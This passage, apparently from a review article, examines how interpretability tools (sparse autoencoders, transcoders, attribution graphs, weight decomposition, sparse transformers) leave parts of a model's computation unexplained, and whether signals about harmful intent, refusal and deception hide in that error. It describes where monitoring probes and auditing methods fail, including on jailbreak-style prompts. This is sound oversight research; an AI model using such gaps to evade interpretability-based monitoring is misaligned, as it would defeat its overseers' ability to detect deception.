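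An incomplete circuit can also be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so that it learned to rely on gender. They found a circuit of 67 latents and deleted the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. They could confirm the repair because they had data labelled for both profession and gender, but an auditor looking for a hidden goal would normally have no comparable labels.

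Circuits small enough to read explain less of a model's behavior than larger ones do. For agreement across a relative clause, the circuits the team interpreted had 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma 2 2B, and both had a faithfulness of 0.21. These scores also exclude the first third of the network, because the earliest nodes mostly respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained different words from the sentences used to find the circuit.

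### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

Anthropic's circuit tracing, from March 2025, uses transcoders in place of SAEs and handles the error differently. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These transcoders predict each MLP's output from the latents at that layer and all earlier ones:

predicted output at layer ℓ = sum over layers j ≤ ℓ of D(j→ℓ)·a(j)

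Here a(j) lists the strengths of the latents at layer j, and D(j→ℓ) is a learned matrix that converts them into a contribution to layer ℓ's output. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with 88 active per token on average and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active per token, but its error was higher, at 21.7%. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

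The replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP at once, while attention runs as usual. Its most likely next token matched the original 18-layer model's on 50% of the test prompts. To leave out trivial predictions, the team had kept only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on all text would probably be higher. Errors also compound, because each layer receives inputs that earlier errors have altered. For example, if each of the transcoder's 17 layers independently had a 4% chance of changing the answer, the answer would stay the same about half the time (0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.5).

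A replacement model that gives the same answer as the original model half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model once and record its attention patterns, the factors by which it rescales activations between layers, and the transcoder's error at every layer and token. They then hold these fixed and add each recorded error back to the transcoder's prediction. The local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and outputs exactly.

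This exact match is true by construction and provides no evidence that the transcoder is any good. Suppose one coordinate of an MLP's output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 7. The recorded error is 3, and 7 + 3 = 10. A useless transcoder that always predicts 0 would have a recorded error of 10, and the total would still be 10. A mismatch can appear only when the activations change. If a researcher alters an earlier activation so that the real output becomes 14 and the prediction becomes 8, the local replacement model gives 8 + 3 = 11 instead of 14, because the recorded error stays at 3.

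The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model. Because attention and rescaling are fixed, each connection is a simple product:

contribution of s to t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

The contributions arriving at a latent add up exactly to the score that determines whether it fires. Error nodes send contributions to later nodes but receive none. A researcher can therefore see that an error helped to activate a latent, but can't trace what caused the error.

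### How much of a graph comes from error nodes

Two scores measure how much a graph depends on its error nodes. For both, the team divides the absolute size of each contribution to a node by the total for that node, so that every node's inputs sum to 1. For example, in a graph with one latent and one output, the latent might get 0.8 of its input from tokens and 0.2 from an error node. The output might get 0.7 from the latent, 0.1 directly from tokens and 0.2 from an error node.

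The replacement score traces all the influence on the output back to where it started and counts the share that started at tokens:

0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66

The other 0.34 comes from errors, 0.2 directly and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 through the latent. In a larger graph, the calculation adds up the influence along paths of every length. If A is the matrix of input shares, the total influence is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.

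The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. In the example, the share is 0.8 for the latent and 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 for the output, so the score is 0.80 whatever the weights. Because the score uses only direct inputs, the output's connection to the latent counts in full even though a fifth of the latent's own input is unexplained. This score is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' completeness, which tests for missing backups by removing parts.

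Completeness and replacement scores diverge as explanations get longer. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step of a chain, completeness stays at 0.80, while the replacement score falls to 0.64 after two steps, 0.33 after five and 0.11 after ten. For one example graph from the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Path length could explain most of the difference in replacement scores. In another pair of example graphs, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives about 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives about 0.40, close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37.

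A graph with shorter paths and a better replacement score can still give a less accurate account of the model's steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph collapses them all into latents at the first layer. This makes it easier to read, but it cannot show the Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, as the per-layer graph does. Ameisen and colleagues note that if these latents also reinforce each other in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is misrepresenting the mechanism.

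Adding up absolute sizes also counts inputs that cancel each other out. Suppose a latent receives +5 and −5 from two other latents and +1 from an error node. The first two cancel, so the net input comes entirely from the error node. But the error node contributes only 1/11 of the absolute total, so the latent counts as 91% explained. Neither score therefore measures the share of the behaviour that a graph explains.

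Pruning lowers the scores because discarded nodes count as error. In a graph for another acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default setting) and 0.58 with 27. The diagrams in the paper are simpler still. They show groups of latents the team considered interesting and often omit necessary but dull ones, such as those that mark a prompt as a maths problem. The team deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for.

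### Whether the model uses the mechanisms in the graph

Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model "mechanistically faithful" if it responds to interventions the way the original model does. A transcoder could have no error on its training data and still compute the outputs differently from the MLPs, just as a dictionary can reconstruct activations with the wrong features. The transcoder's outputs might then differ from the MLPs' on unfamiliar inputs.

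To test whether the graph's connections predict the effects of interventions, the team disabled each latent in turn on 20 prompts and measured how the later latents changed in the original model. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which latents affect which, at least on prompts like these.

A stricter test was to make the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compare the effects on later layers. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared difference of about 0.4. The differences then grew from layer to layer. The effects still pointed in broadly similar directions, but their sizes could differ greatly. The team suspects that freezing the rescaling factors causes much of this.

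In these experiments, larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately but did not make the replacement respond more like the original model. The directions of their effects matched the original slightly less well, and the mismatch in size got worse.

The interventions in the paper's case studies mostly had the effects that the graphs predicted, which seems to conflict with these results, but they were much more lenient tests. The team usually changed a whole group of latents at once, tried several ranges of layers, and used the range with the largest effect. Setting latents to zero often changed too little, so the team set them to negative multiples of their original strength. They also held the attention patterns fixed. Under these conditions, a direct connection from one latent to the next is almost guaranteed to pass, because the graph and the intervention rely on the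 same arithmetic. An effect that also reaches a third latent or the output, as the graph predicts, is more informative. It is decent evidence for the mechanism in outline, but weak evidence that nothing else contributes.

### Mechanisms that the graphs miss

The largest omission is why the model attends to particular tokens. An attribution graph includes the information that attention moves from one token to another, but it treats the attention pattern as given. For "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attends to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word, "Aunt". Similarly, when the model answers a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a latent that fires on the correct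 option, but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases like these and describe some of the resulting graphs as "essentially useless".

Explaining attention is hard because each attention score depends on two activations at once. If x is the activation of the token that is attending, y that of the token it might attend to, and W a matrix belonging to the attention head, the score is xᵀWy up to scaling. With a dictionary, each activation becomes a reconstruction plus an error, and the product has four terms:

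xᵀWy = x̂ᵀWŷ + x̂ᵀWe′ + eᵀWŷ + eᵀWe′

Here e is the error for x and e′ is the error for y. Only the first term consists entirely of latents. With 100 active latents for each token, that term contains 10,000 pairs, and there is a separate set for every head and every pair of tokens. Ameisen and colleagues proposed attributing attention to such pairs and training interpretable replacements for whole attention layers. Other researchers have since built one such replacement layer, the low-rank sparse decomposition tested on Pythia-160M. Its units are more readable, but it also leaves some error.

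A graph also omits latents that did not fire, although an answer can depend on their inactivity. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" latents, which other latents suppress when a question is about a familiar person. To explain why the model invents an answer about an obscure person, researchers must explain why the "can't answer" latents were inactive, but those latents won't appear in the graph. The team found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the unknown "Michael Batkin", and had to suspect such a mechanism before choosing that comparison. An explanation of why a model complied with a request it normally refuses could have the same gap.

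Omitting attention patterns and inactive latents does not lower a graph's scores, because they are not nodes and so do not count as errors. A graph could in principle score 1 on both completeness and replacement while leaving out the crucial step.

In other cases, error nodes hide the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues traced a prompt in which a user asked for malicious software in deliberately garbled text, and the model refused. The graph contained latents related to refusal at the point where the reply began, but nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. These made the gap in the explanation obvious, but the team could not trace what in the request had triggered the refusal. They were not surprised, because a transcoder is likely to do badly on text so far from the ordinary. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards are often unusual in this way, so a transcoder's average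 error on ordinary text is a poor guide to how well it covers the prompts that matter most for safety.

The latents that do appear can have the wrong labels. Addition was the easiest case to check, since Ameisen and colleagues could test a latent on every pair of two-digit numbers. They still found many mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. For example, they had labeled a latent as representing any sum ending in 5, when it represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They expect labels to be considerably worse for fuzzier concepts, such as different kinds of refusal.

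### Circuits built from the network's own parts

Researchers can avoid error nodes by building circuits only from attention heads, MLPs and neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether such circuits identify how a model does a particular task. They used six tasks, including addition, science questions and the "Mary and John" task, and five open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of units with the largest estimated effects. The task's circuit was the set of units selected in at least half of the examples.

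When the units were attention heads and whole MLPs, the circuits were consistent. In the median case, 89% of the units selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit under one selection method and 78% under another. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks, because different tasks' circuits shared most of their units, largely MLPs. Under the first method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Under the second, the difference was 5.4 points. In the two Gemma models, the first method's circuits consisted almost entirely of MLPs (93.5% and 98.5%). A circuit that lists a whole MLP as one node has no reconstruction error, but it explains very little because each MLP contains thousands of neurons.

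Neurons had the opposite problem. Removing a task's neuron circuit hurt that task far more than removing another task's circuit did. But typically only about 4% of the neurons selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit, so the circuit described very little of what happened on any one example.

The choice of selection method also changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. For heads and MLPs, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If the circuits in each pair were the same size, the first pair would share about 37% of their units and the second pair about 72%.

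Li and Subramani also report preliminary evidence that circuits built from learned features do not solve these problems. If this is confirmed, a circuit found in one set of deceptive answers may not be the mechanism behind others, and disabling it could damage unrelated abilities.

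## Methods that try to shrink the unexplained part

The simplest way to reduce a dictionary's error is to let more latents be active on each token. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary SAEs with 65,536 latents on four layers of Pythia-1.4B. Going from 40 to 320 active latents per token raised explained variance from 0.823 to 0.902, so the FVU fell from 0.177 to 0.098. However, this leaves 320 latents to interpret for each token at each layer.

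Widening the dictionary can lower the FVU without increasing the number of active latents. On the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted for Gemma 2 9B, going from about 16,000 latents to a million cuts the FVU from 0.31 to 0.22, with about 60 active in both cases. But the description of each token gets longer, because specifying which 60 latents are active takes about 570 bits when there are 16,384 to choose from and about 930 bits when there are 1,048,576. There are also 64 times as many latents to label.

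### Searching harder for the right latents

Researchers can also keep a dictionary and replace its encoder with a slower search, such as matching pursuit. Engels and colleagues tried a similar search, which lowered the FVU by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. They suspect the search mostly corrects easy linear mistakes, such as reconstructions that are slightly too short. Gemma Scope's are about 10% shorter than the activations.

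Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, got a much bigger improvement. Matching pursuit shortened the error vector by 15% to 25%, which cut its squared length by roughly 28% to 44%. But these dictionaries are unusual because each latent's direction can use only a few of the activation's coordinates, as few as 7 out of 512, and the encoder has to reuse the decoder's directions. Such an encoder probably leaves more mistakes to correct. In Qwen2.5-3B, matching pursuit raised the loss recovered by 0.073 for the most restricted dictionary, but by only 0.003 to 0.007 for small dictionaries without the restriction.

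The search is also about 140 times slower than the encoder, processing 13,000 tokens per second compared with 1.8 million on the same graphics card. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed in synthetic tests of matching pursuit that a better fit does not always mean better latents.

### Training on narrower text, or on the error

A dictionary of a given size can cover one subject in more detail than it can cover general text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers and compared them with Google's general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance and recovered more of the model's loss.

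The latents also changed. The medical dictionary had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for disturbances of taste, while the published examples from Gemma Scope include latents for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". Descriptions of both kinds predicted very well when the latent would fire, with F1 scores of 1.00 for mononucleosis and 0.98 for "often". A high interpretability score therefore does not indicate that a dictionary covers the subject of interest.

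The medical SAE uses its latents for medicine, so whatever the model computes about other subjects is likely to end up in the error. An auditor would also have to know which text to train the SAE on. *Resurrecting the Salmon* cites work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on general pretraining text had no latents for refusing requests, while SAEs trained on chat data did.

One can add to a general SAE instead of training a new one for each domain. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) describes a second SAE that learns to predict the first one's error vectors on text from the new domain. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. This leaves the original latents unchanged, whereas retraining the whole SAE on the new text can damage them.

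The improvement still requires more latents. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that combining the outputs of several SAEs is equivalent to joining their dictionaries into one. Two SAEs that each have 16,000 latents, 60 of them active, are equivalent to one SAE with 32,000 latents, 120 of them active.

Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of one dictionary's error, with FVUs of 0.54 and 0.59, which gives a rough idea of what a second SAE could achieve. If a single SAE left about 56% of the whole error unexplained, the total FVU would fall from 0.31 to about 0.17. That is slightly below the floor of 0.186 that they had fitted, but the floor assumes about 60 active latents, and the combined dictionary would use more.

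Some of the new latents may describe the first dictionary's mistakes rather than the network's features. In the earlier four-coordinate example, the latent along (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) left an error of (0, 0.8, −0.6, 0). A second SAE could remove this error with a latent in the error's direction. If the network has one feature in the middle two coordinates, the combined dictionary describes it with two latents, neither of which points in the feature's direction.

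### Training for the model's output

The SAEs described so far learn to reconstruct activations. In 2024, Braun and colleagues instead trained SAEs "end-to-end", inserting the dictionary into the network during training and penalising changes in the network's next-token probabilities. A dictionary trained this way need not use latents to represent variation that has no effect in later layers.

A dictionary's reconstruction can produce the right output from the wrong internal state. Suppose an activation is (3, 2) and the later layers use only the sum of its coordinates, which is 5. A reconstruction of (5, 0) gives exactly the same output, even though its squared error is 8 and the activation's squared length is only 13. An explanation based on this dictionary would attribute the whole sum to the first coordinate, when both coordinates contribute to it in the network. It would also mislead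 anyone who then studied an input on which the network treats the two coordinates differently.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found some evidence of this problem when they compared transcoders with their own method, which also trains on the model's output. Their method did better than transcoders trained in the usual way to imitate the MLPs. That advantage disappeared when the training objectives matched, but the transcoders overfitted to whichever objective they were trained on and did worse when the evaluation differed from the training.

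### Encoding only what each layer adds

Poduval and colleagues changed the target in another way, with a residualized SAE (ReSAE) that describes only what is new at each layer. Much of the residual stream at one layer is carried over from earlier layers, and separately trained SAEs have to describe this part again every time.

Let h₁ and h₂ be the activations at two chosen layers. Poduval and colleagues first fit a matrix A and an offset c so that Ah₁ + c predicts h₂ as closely as possible. They then train the second layer's SAE on the part that this prediction misses:

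r = h₂ − (Ah₁ + c)

To rebuild the full activation, they add the SAE's reconstruction r̂ to a prediction made from the first layer's reconstruction:

ĥ₂ = Aĥ₁ + c + r̂

If h₁ is (4, 2), h₂ is (4, 3), and the fitted map copies h₁, then r is (0, 1). An ordinary SAE has to encode both the 4 and the 3, but a ReSAE only has to encode the 1.

ReSAEs do worse than ordinary SAEs on explained variance, the usual measure. In Pythia-1.4B they explained between 0.780 and 0.864 of the variance, depending on the number of active latents, compared with 0.823 to 0.902 for ordinary SAEs. But ReSAEs did less damage when Poduval and colleagues replaced four, five or seven layers of Gemma-2-9B at once. They added between 0.743 and 1.093 nats of loss, while ordinary SAEs added between 1.591 and 2.371. This means that ReSAEs cut the typical probability of the correct token to between 34% and 48% of its original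 value, and ordinary SAEs cut it to between 9% and 20%. Both results are poor, but choosing by explained variance would have meant picking ordinary SAEs, which added about twice as much loss.

Part of the reason is probably that replacing an earlier layer alters the activations at later layers, so an ordinary SAE there receives inputs unlike those it trained on. A ReSAE subtracts the prediction made from the altered earlier layer, which removes much of the change before the result reaches the SAE. The fitted map may also handle dominant directions like those Delisle and Tan removed before training, though Poduval and colleagues did not test this. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing those directions cut the added loss while hardly changing the explained variance.

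One drawback of ReSAEs is that the reconstruction at a later layer depends on the latents of all the chosen layers before it. With 160 active latents at each of seven layers, the last reconstruction is a sum of up to 1,120 directions, most of which have passed through one or more large matrices that nobody has interpreted. When the replaced layers ran in sequence in Pythia-1.4B, ReSAEs also did worse than ordinary SAEs at the lowest numbers of active latents, and did better only at 160 and 320.

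On one test with Pythia-1.4B, however, ordinary SAEs scored higher than ReSAEs in all eight comparisons. The test deletes latents to stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute, much as Marks and colleagues did with gender in their professor and nurse classifier. Although explained variance was a poor target for replacing several layers, preserving the loss was not a reliable guide to this kind of editing. Researchers have to choose a target to suit the dictionary's purpose, and a purpose such as finding whatever might be dangerous is hard to turn into a training loss.

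### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition aims to split a network's weights, which are the same for every input, into parts so that each input needs only a few. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced one version. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), this version trains the parts to sum to the original weights and, for each example, keeps only those with the largest estimated effect. A later version uses simpler parts and learns to predict which ones an input needs.

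Bushnaq and colleagues extended this to a whole language model, though a small one, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part reads the activation along one direction, v, and writes its output along another, u. It does nothing when the activation has no component along v. Δ is whatever the parts miss, so including it makes the sum exact by definition, just as adding an error vector makes a reconstruction exact.

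A second network then predicts, for each token, how important each part is on a scale from 0 to 1. Δ always gets a 0. Researchers should be able to remove any combination of parts that score 0, wholly or partially, without changing the output. Suppose one part adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so they would pass a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together. But removing only one changes the output by 3, so both should count as important. There are too many combinations to check, so training includes a search for the most damaging ones.

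The finished decomposition has about 10,000 working parts, of which an average of 205 are important for any one token. The table shows how well the model predicts text when Δ is removed and different sets of parts are kept. The last column gives the fraction of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Parts in use | Loss (nats) | Training compute recovered |
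|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All parts, with unimportant ones randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Δ contains very little of what is missing, since removing it adds only 0.01 nats. Most of the damage comes from removing the parts labelled unimportant, so the unexplained computation is mainly spread over thousands of parts that the explanation ignores. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations of these parts, and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the output was ruined. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such searches would not be desirable, but the ignored parts can evidently still change the output greatly in some combinations.

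The 8–27% of compute recovered compares well with the 10% for GPT-4, especially since the GPT-4 figure is for replacing one layer, while this decomposition covers every weight matrix except those that convert tokens to and from vectors. But a four-layer model is much simpler than GPT-4, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well.

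Scaling the method up takes enormous compute. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce this by decomposing only what the network does on chosen inputs and leaving everything else in a large catch-all component. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that deals with CSS, the language for styling web pages, using about 7% of the compute needed to decompose the whole model. In a 12-layer model, they deleted and rewired memorised sequences with negligible side effects on other inputs. This approach is useful for studying a known behaviour. For an unknown behaviour, it has the same limitation as a medical SAE, because the behaviour would probably be in the catch-all component.

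### Training networks with sparse weights

Researchers can also train networks to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest entries in each weight matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron in such a network has few connections, which makes it harder for one concept to be spread over many neurons.

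The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other node fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

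Circuits in weight-sparse transformers consist of the network's own parts, so they have no reconstruction error. Researchers have also used them to predict correctly how the model handles unfamiliar inputs. The circuit for counting nested brackets averages over all the preceding text, which suggested that a long list would dilute the count. The complete model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

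The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable dense ones.

Much of the sparse network also remains unexplained. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses 9 of them, and the other 32 presumably serve other tasks. The bracket-counting circuit is more entangled. Its six main channels alone have 283 connections, and the team doubts that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

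To explain a model that people use, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary, and point out that each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations. The bridge's translation is imperfect, so there is still an error vector, now between the sparse model that researchers can read and the dense model in use.

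### The trade-off between error and legibility

It is easy to eliminate error without explaining anything. Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 coordinates. A dictionary with two latents for each coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative, and no limit on how many can be active, would reconstruct every activation exactly. Its FVU would be zero, and a circuit built from it would have no error nodes, but its latents would just be the original coordinates split by sign.

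Limiting the number of active latents doesn't rule out empty explanations. A dictionary could store a separate latent for every activation in its training data. It would then have an L0 of 1 and no error on that data, but it would only be a lookup table. *Resurrecting the Salmon* warns that very wide dictionaries come to resemble such a table. Parameter decomposition has a similar problem. As Bushnaq and colleagues note, one could treat the whole model as a single component and call the decomposition complete. They prevent this by making every component simple and by penalising components that are needed for many inputs.

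An error score is therefore informative only alongside a measure of the explanation's complexity, and researchers have not agreed on one. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared their parts with transcoder latents, they separately counted active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed MLP output, and total active parameters. A low count also does not guarantee that a person can understand the explanation. Gao and colleagues treat circuit size as only a proxy for how understandable a circuit is. They checked three of their circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

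## Searches for safety-relevant information in the unexplained part

Even a small unexplained part could contain what an auditor most needs to know, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer is a lie. The direct test is to train the same kind of detector on the activation, its reconstruction and the error vector, then compare their performance. Researchers have run parts of this test for harmful intent, refusal and deception. In the study of harmful intent, a detector trained on activations ranked almost every pair of unfamiliar prompts correctly, while one trained on reconstructions misranked about one pair in 20.

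### A test with three detectors

The usual detector is a linear probe, which multiplies each coordinate of a vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. In a probe for harmful prompts, a higher total means the prompt is more likely to be harmful. Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher total than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

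For a fixed set of weights a, the probe's total splits in the same way as the activation:

a·x = a·x̂ + a·e

In the earlier four-coordinate example, the activation was (4, 2, 1, 2), the reconstruction (4, 1.2, 1.6, 0) and the error (0, 0.8, −0.6, 2). Suppose that only the fourth coordinate indicates whether a request is harmful, so the probe's weights are (0, 0, 0, 1). The probe outputs 2 on the activation, 0 on the reconstruction and 2 on the error. An auditor who looked only at the active latents would miss the signal.

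A probe that works on the error suggests that the dictionary missed something if the matching probe on the reconstruction fails. Success on the error alone doesn't prove this, because reconstructions tend to be slightly shorter vectors than the activations they approximate. If the reconstruction of an activation x were exactly 0.9x, the error would be 0.1x, and a probe could rank prompts equally well from either.

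Even that result would show only that the information is present. A probe picks up anything that correlates with its label, including by-products of earlier processing that later layers ignore. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the error and observe the model's behaviour. They can delete the error by replacing the original activations with their reconstruction, but this makes the model worse at many things, so if it stops refusing harmful requests, the cause might only be general damage. A more specific test would be to add the error from a harmful prompt to the reconstruction from a harmless one and see whether the model refuses. For comparison, researchers could add the error from a second harmless prompt, which should do similar general damage. If only the harmful prompt's error causes refusals, the model is using something in it.

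An auditor can also miss information that the dictionary has kept. It might be spread over so many latents that none looks important, or sit in a single latent with a misleading label. Probes can distinguish these cases:

| Where the information is | Probe on the whole reconstruction | Probe on one or a few latents | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the error | Fails | Fails | No relevant latent |
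| Spread over many latents | Works | Fails | Many weakly related latents |
| In a latent with the wrong label | Works | Works | A relevant latent that appears to be about something else |

A better dictionary might fix the first problem, but it would do nothing about a wrong label.

### Harmful intent and deception

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well probes on activations and probes on reconstructions detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The activations came from layer 20. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something innocuous, such as a word count. The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different collections, with jailbreaks and innocuous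 instructions absent from the training set.

The probe on activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The probe on Gemma Scope reconstructions scored 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues concluded that the SAE discards relevant information, which would then be in the reconstruction error.

The gap could also arise because the two probes learned different cues. Both fit the training prompts almost perfectly, but the cues available in the reconstructions may not have carried over to new jailbreaks. One could check this by applying the activation probe's weights to the reconstruction and the error separately, to see how much each contributes to the probe's score.

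Harmful intent was also spread over many latents. A probe on the best single latent couldn't fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents could fit the training prompts and handle new prompts of the same kinds, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds. The team had expected the opposite, because they thought a probe on a few clean latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one with access to everything.

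The original dictionaries were trained on ordinary text, so the team tried training them further on conversations. This closed about half the gap between probes on latents and probes on activations, but the gap for whole reconstructions fell by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. Training new SAEs entirely on conversations did no better, and neither did adding the probe's own prompts to the training data. The mismatch in training text therefore seems to explain only part of the failure, although the team thought its measurements might have been too noisy to show small improvements.

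Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the dictionary was at fault, because the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. In that case, even a perfect dictionary would need many latents to express it. They still took the result as evidence against using SAEs for tasks like this one, and moved most of their effort to other research. Other groups' results contributed to that decision. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that adding SAE probes to a collection of ordinary probes didn't consistently improve performance.

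SAE latents seem to retain most of the information about deception, at least at the one layer tested in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026). The paper compares probes on activations with probes on SAE latents in Gemma 2 27B, about two thirds of the way through the network. Probes on latents generally did as well as probes on activations or slightly worse, though they improved some scores in one setting, where the pressure to lie involved potential harm. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research in which probes on activations detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did.

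None of these comparisons includes a probe on the error vector or a swap of errors between honest and deceptive answers. They therefore don't show whether the error in a current model contains information about deception that the latents lack, or whether the model would use it. The lies in these data sets are also of kinds that researchers know how to elicit and label, and the latents might capture rarer kinds less well.

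### Refusal in dictionaries trained on different text

A study of refusal comes closer to measuring safety-relevant information in the error. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, used a known "refusal direction" in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. They found the direction by averaging the activations at the end of 64 harmful instructions and subtracting the average for 64 harmless ones:

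r = mean(x for harmful) − mean(x for harmless)

Removing this direction from the model's activations makes it refuse less often, so the model evidently uses it.

They then calculated the same difference from an SAE's reconstructions, giving r̂. Subtracting one difference from the other leaves

r − r̂ = mean(e for harmful) − mean(e for harmless)

The part of the refusal direction missing from the reconstruction is therefore exactly the difference between the average error on harmful prompts and the average error on harmless prompts. When Kissane and colleagues measured how badly an SAE reconstructed the refusal direction, they also measured how much of that direction was in the error.

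They did this for two SAEs with identical settings, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. One SAE learned from general text, mostly from the web, and the other from conversations with chatbots. On conversations, their usual scores were fairly close:

| Training text | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% | 0.390 |
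| General text | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% | 0.502 |

The SAE trained on general text lost considerably more of the refusal direction than the other SAE did. It also spread what it kept across many latents, so it took more than 32 of them to approximate the direction better than a single latent from the other SAE did. Some of the information was therefore in the error, and the rest was hard to recognise in the latents.

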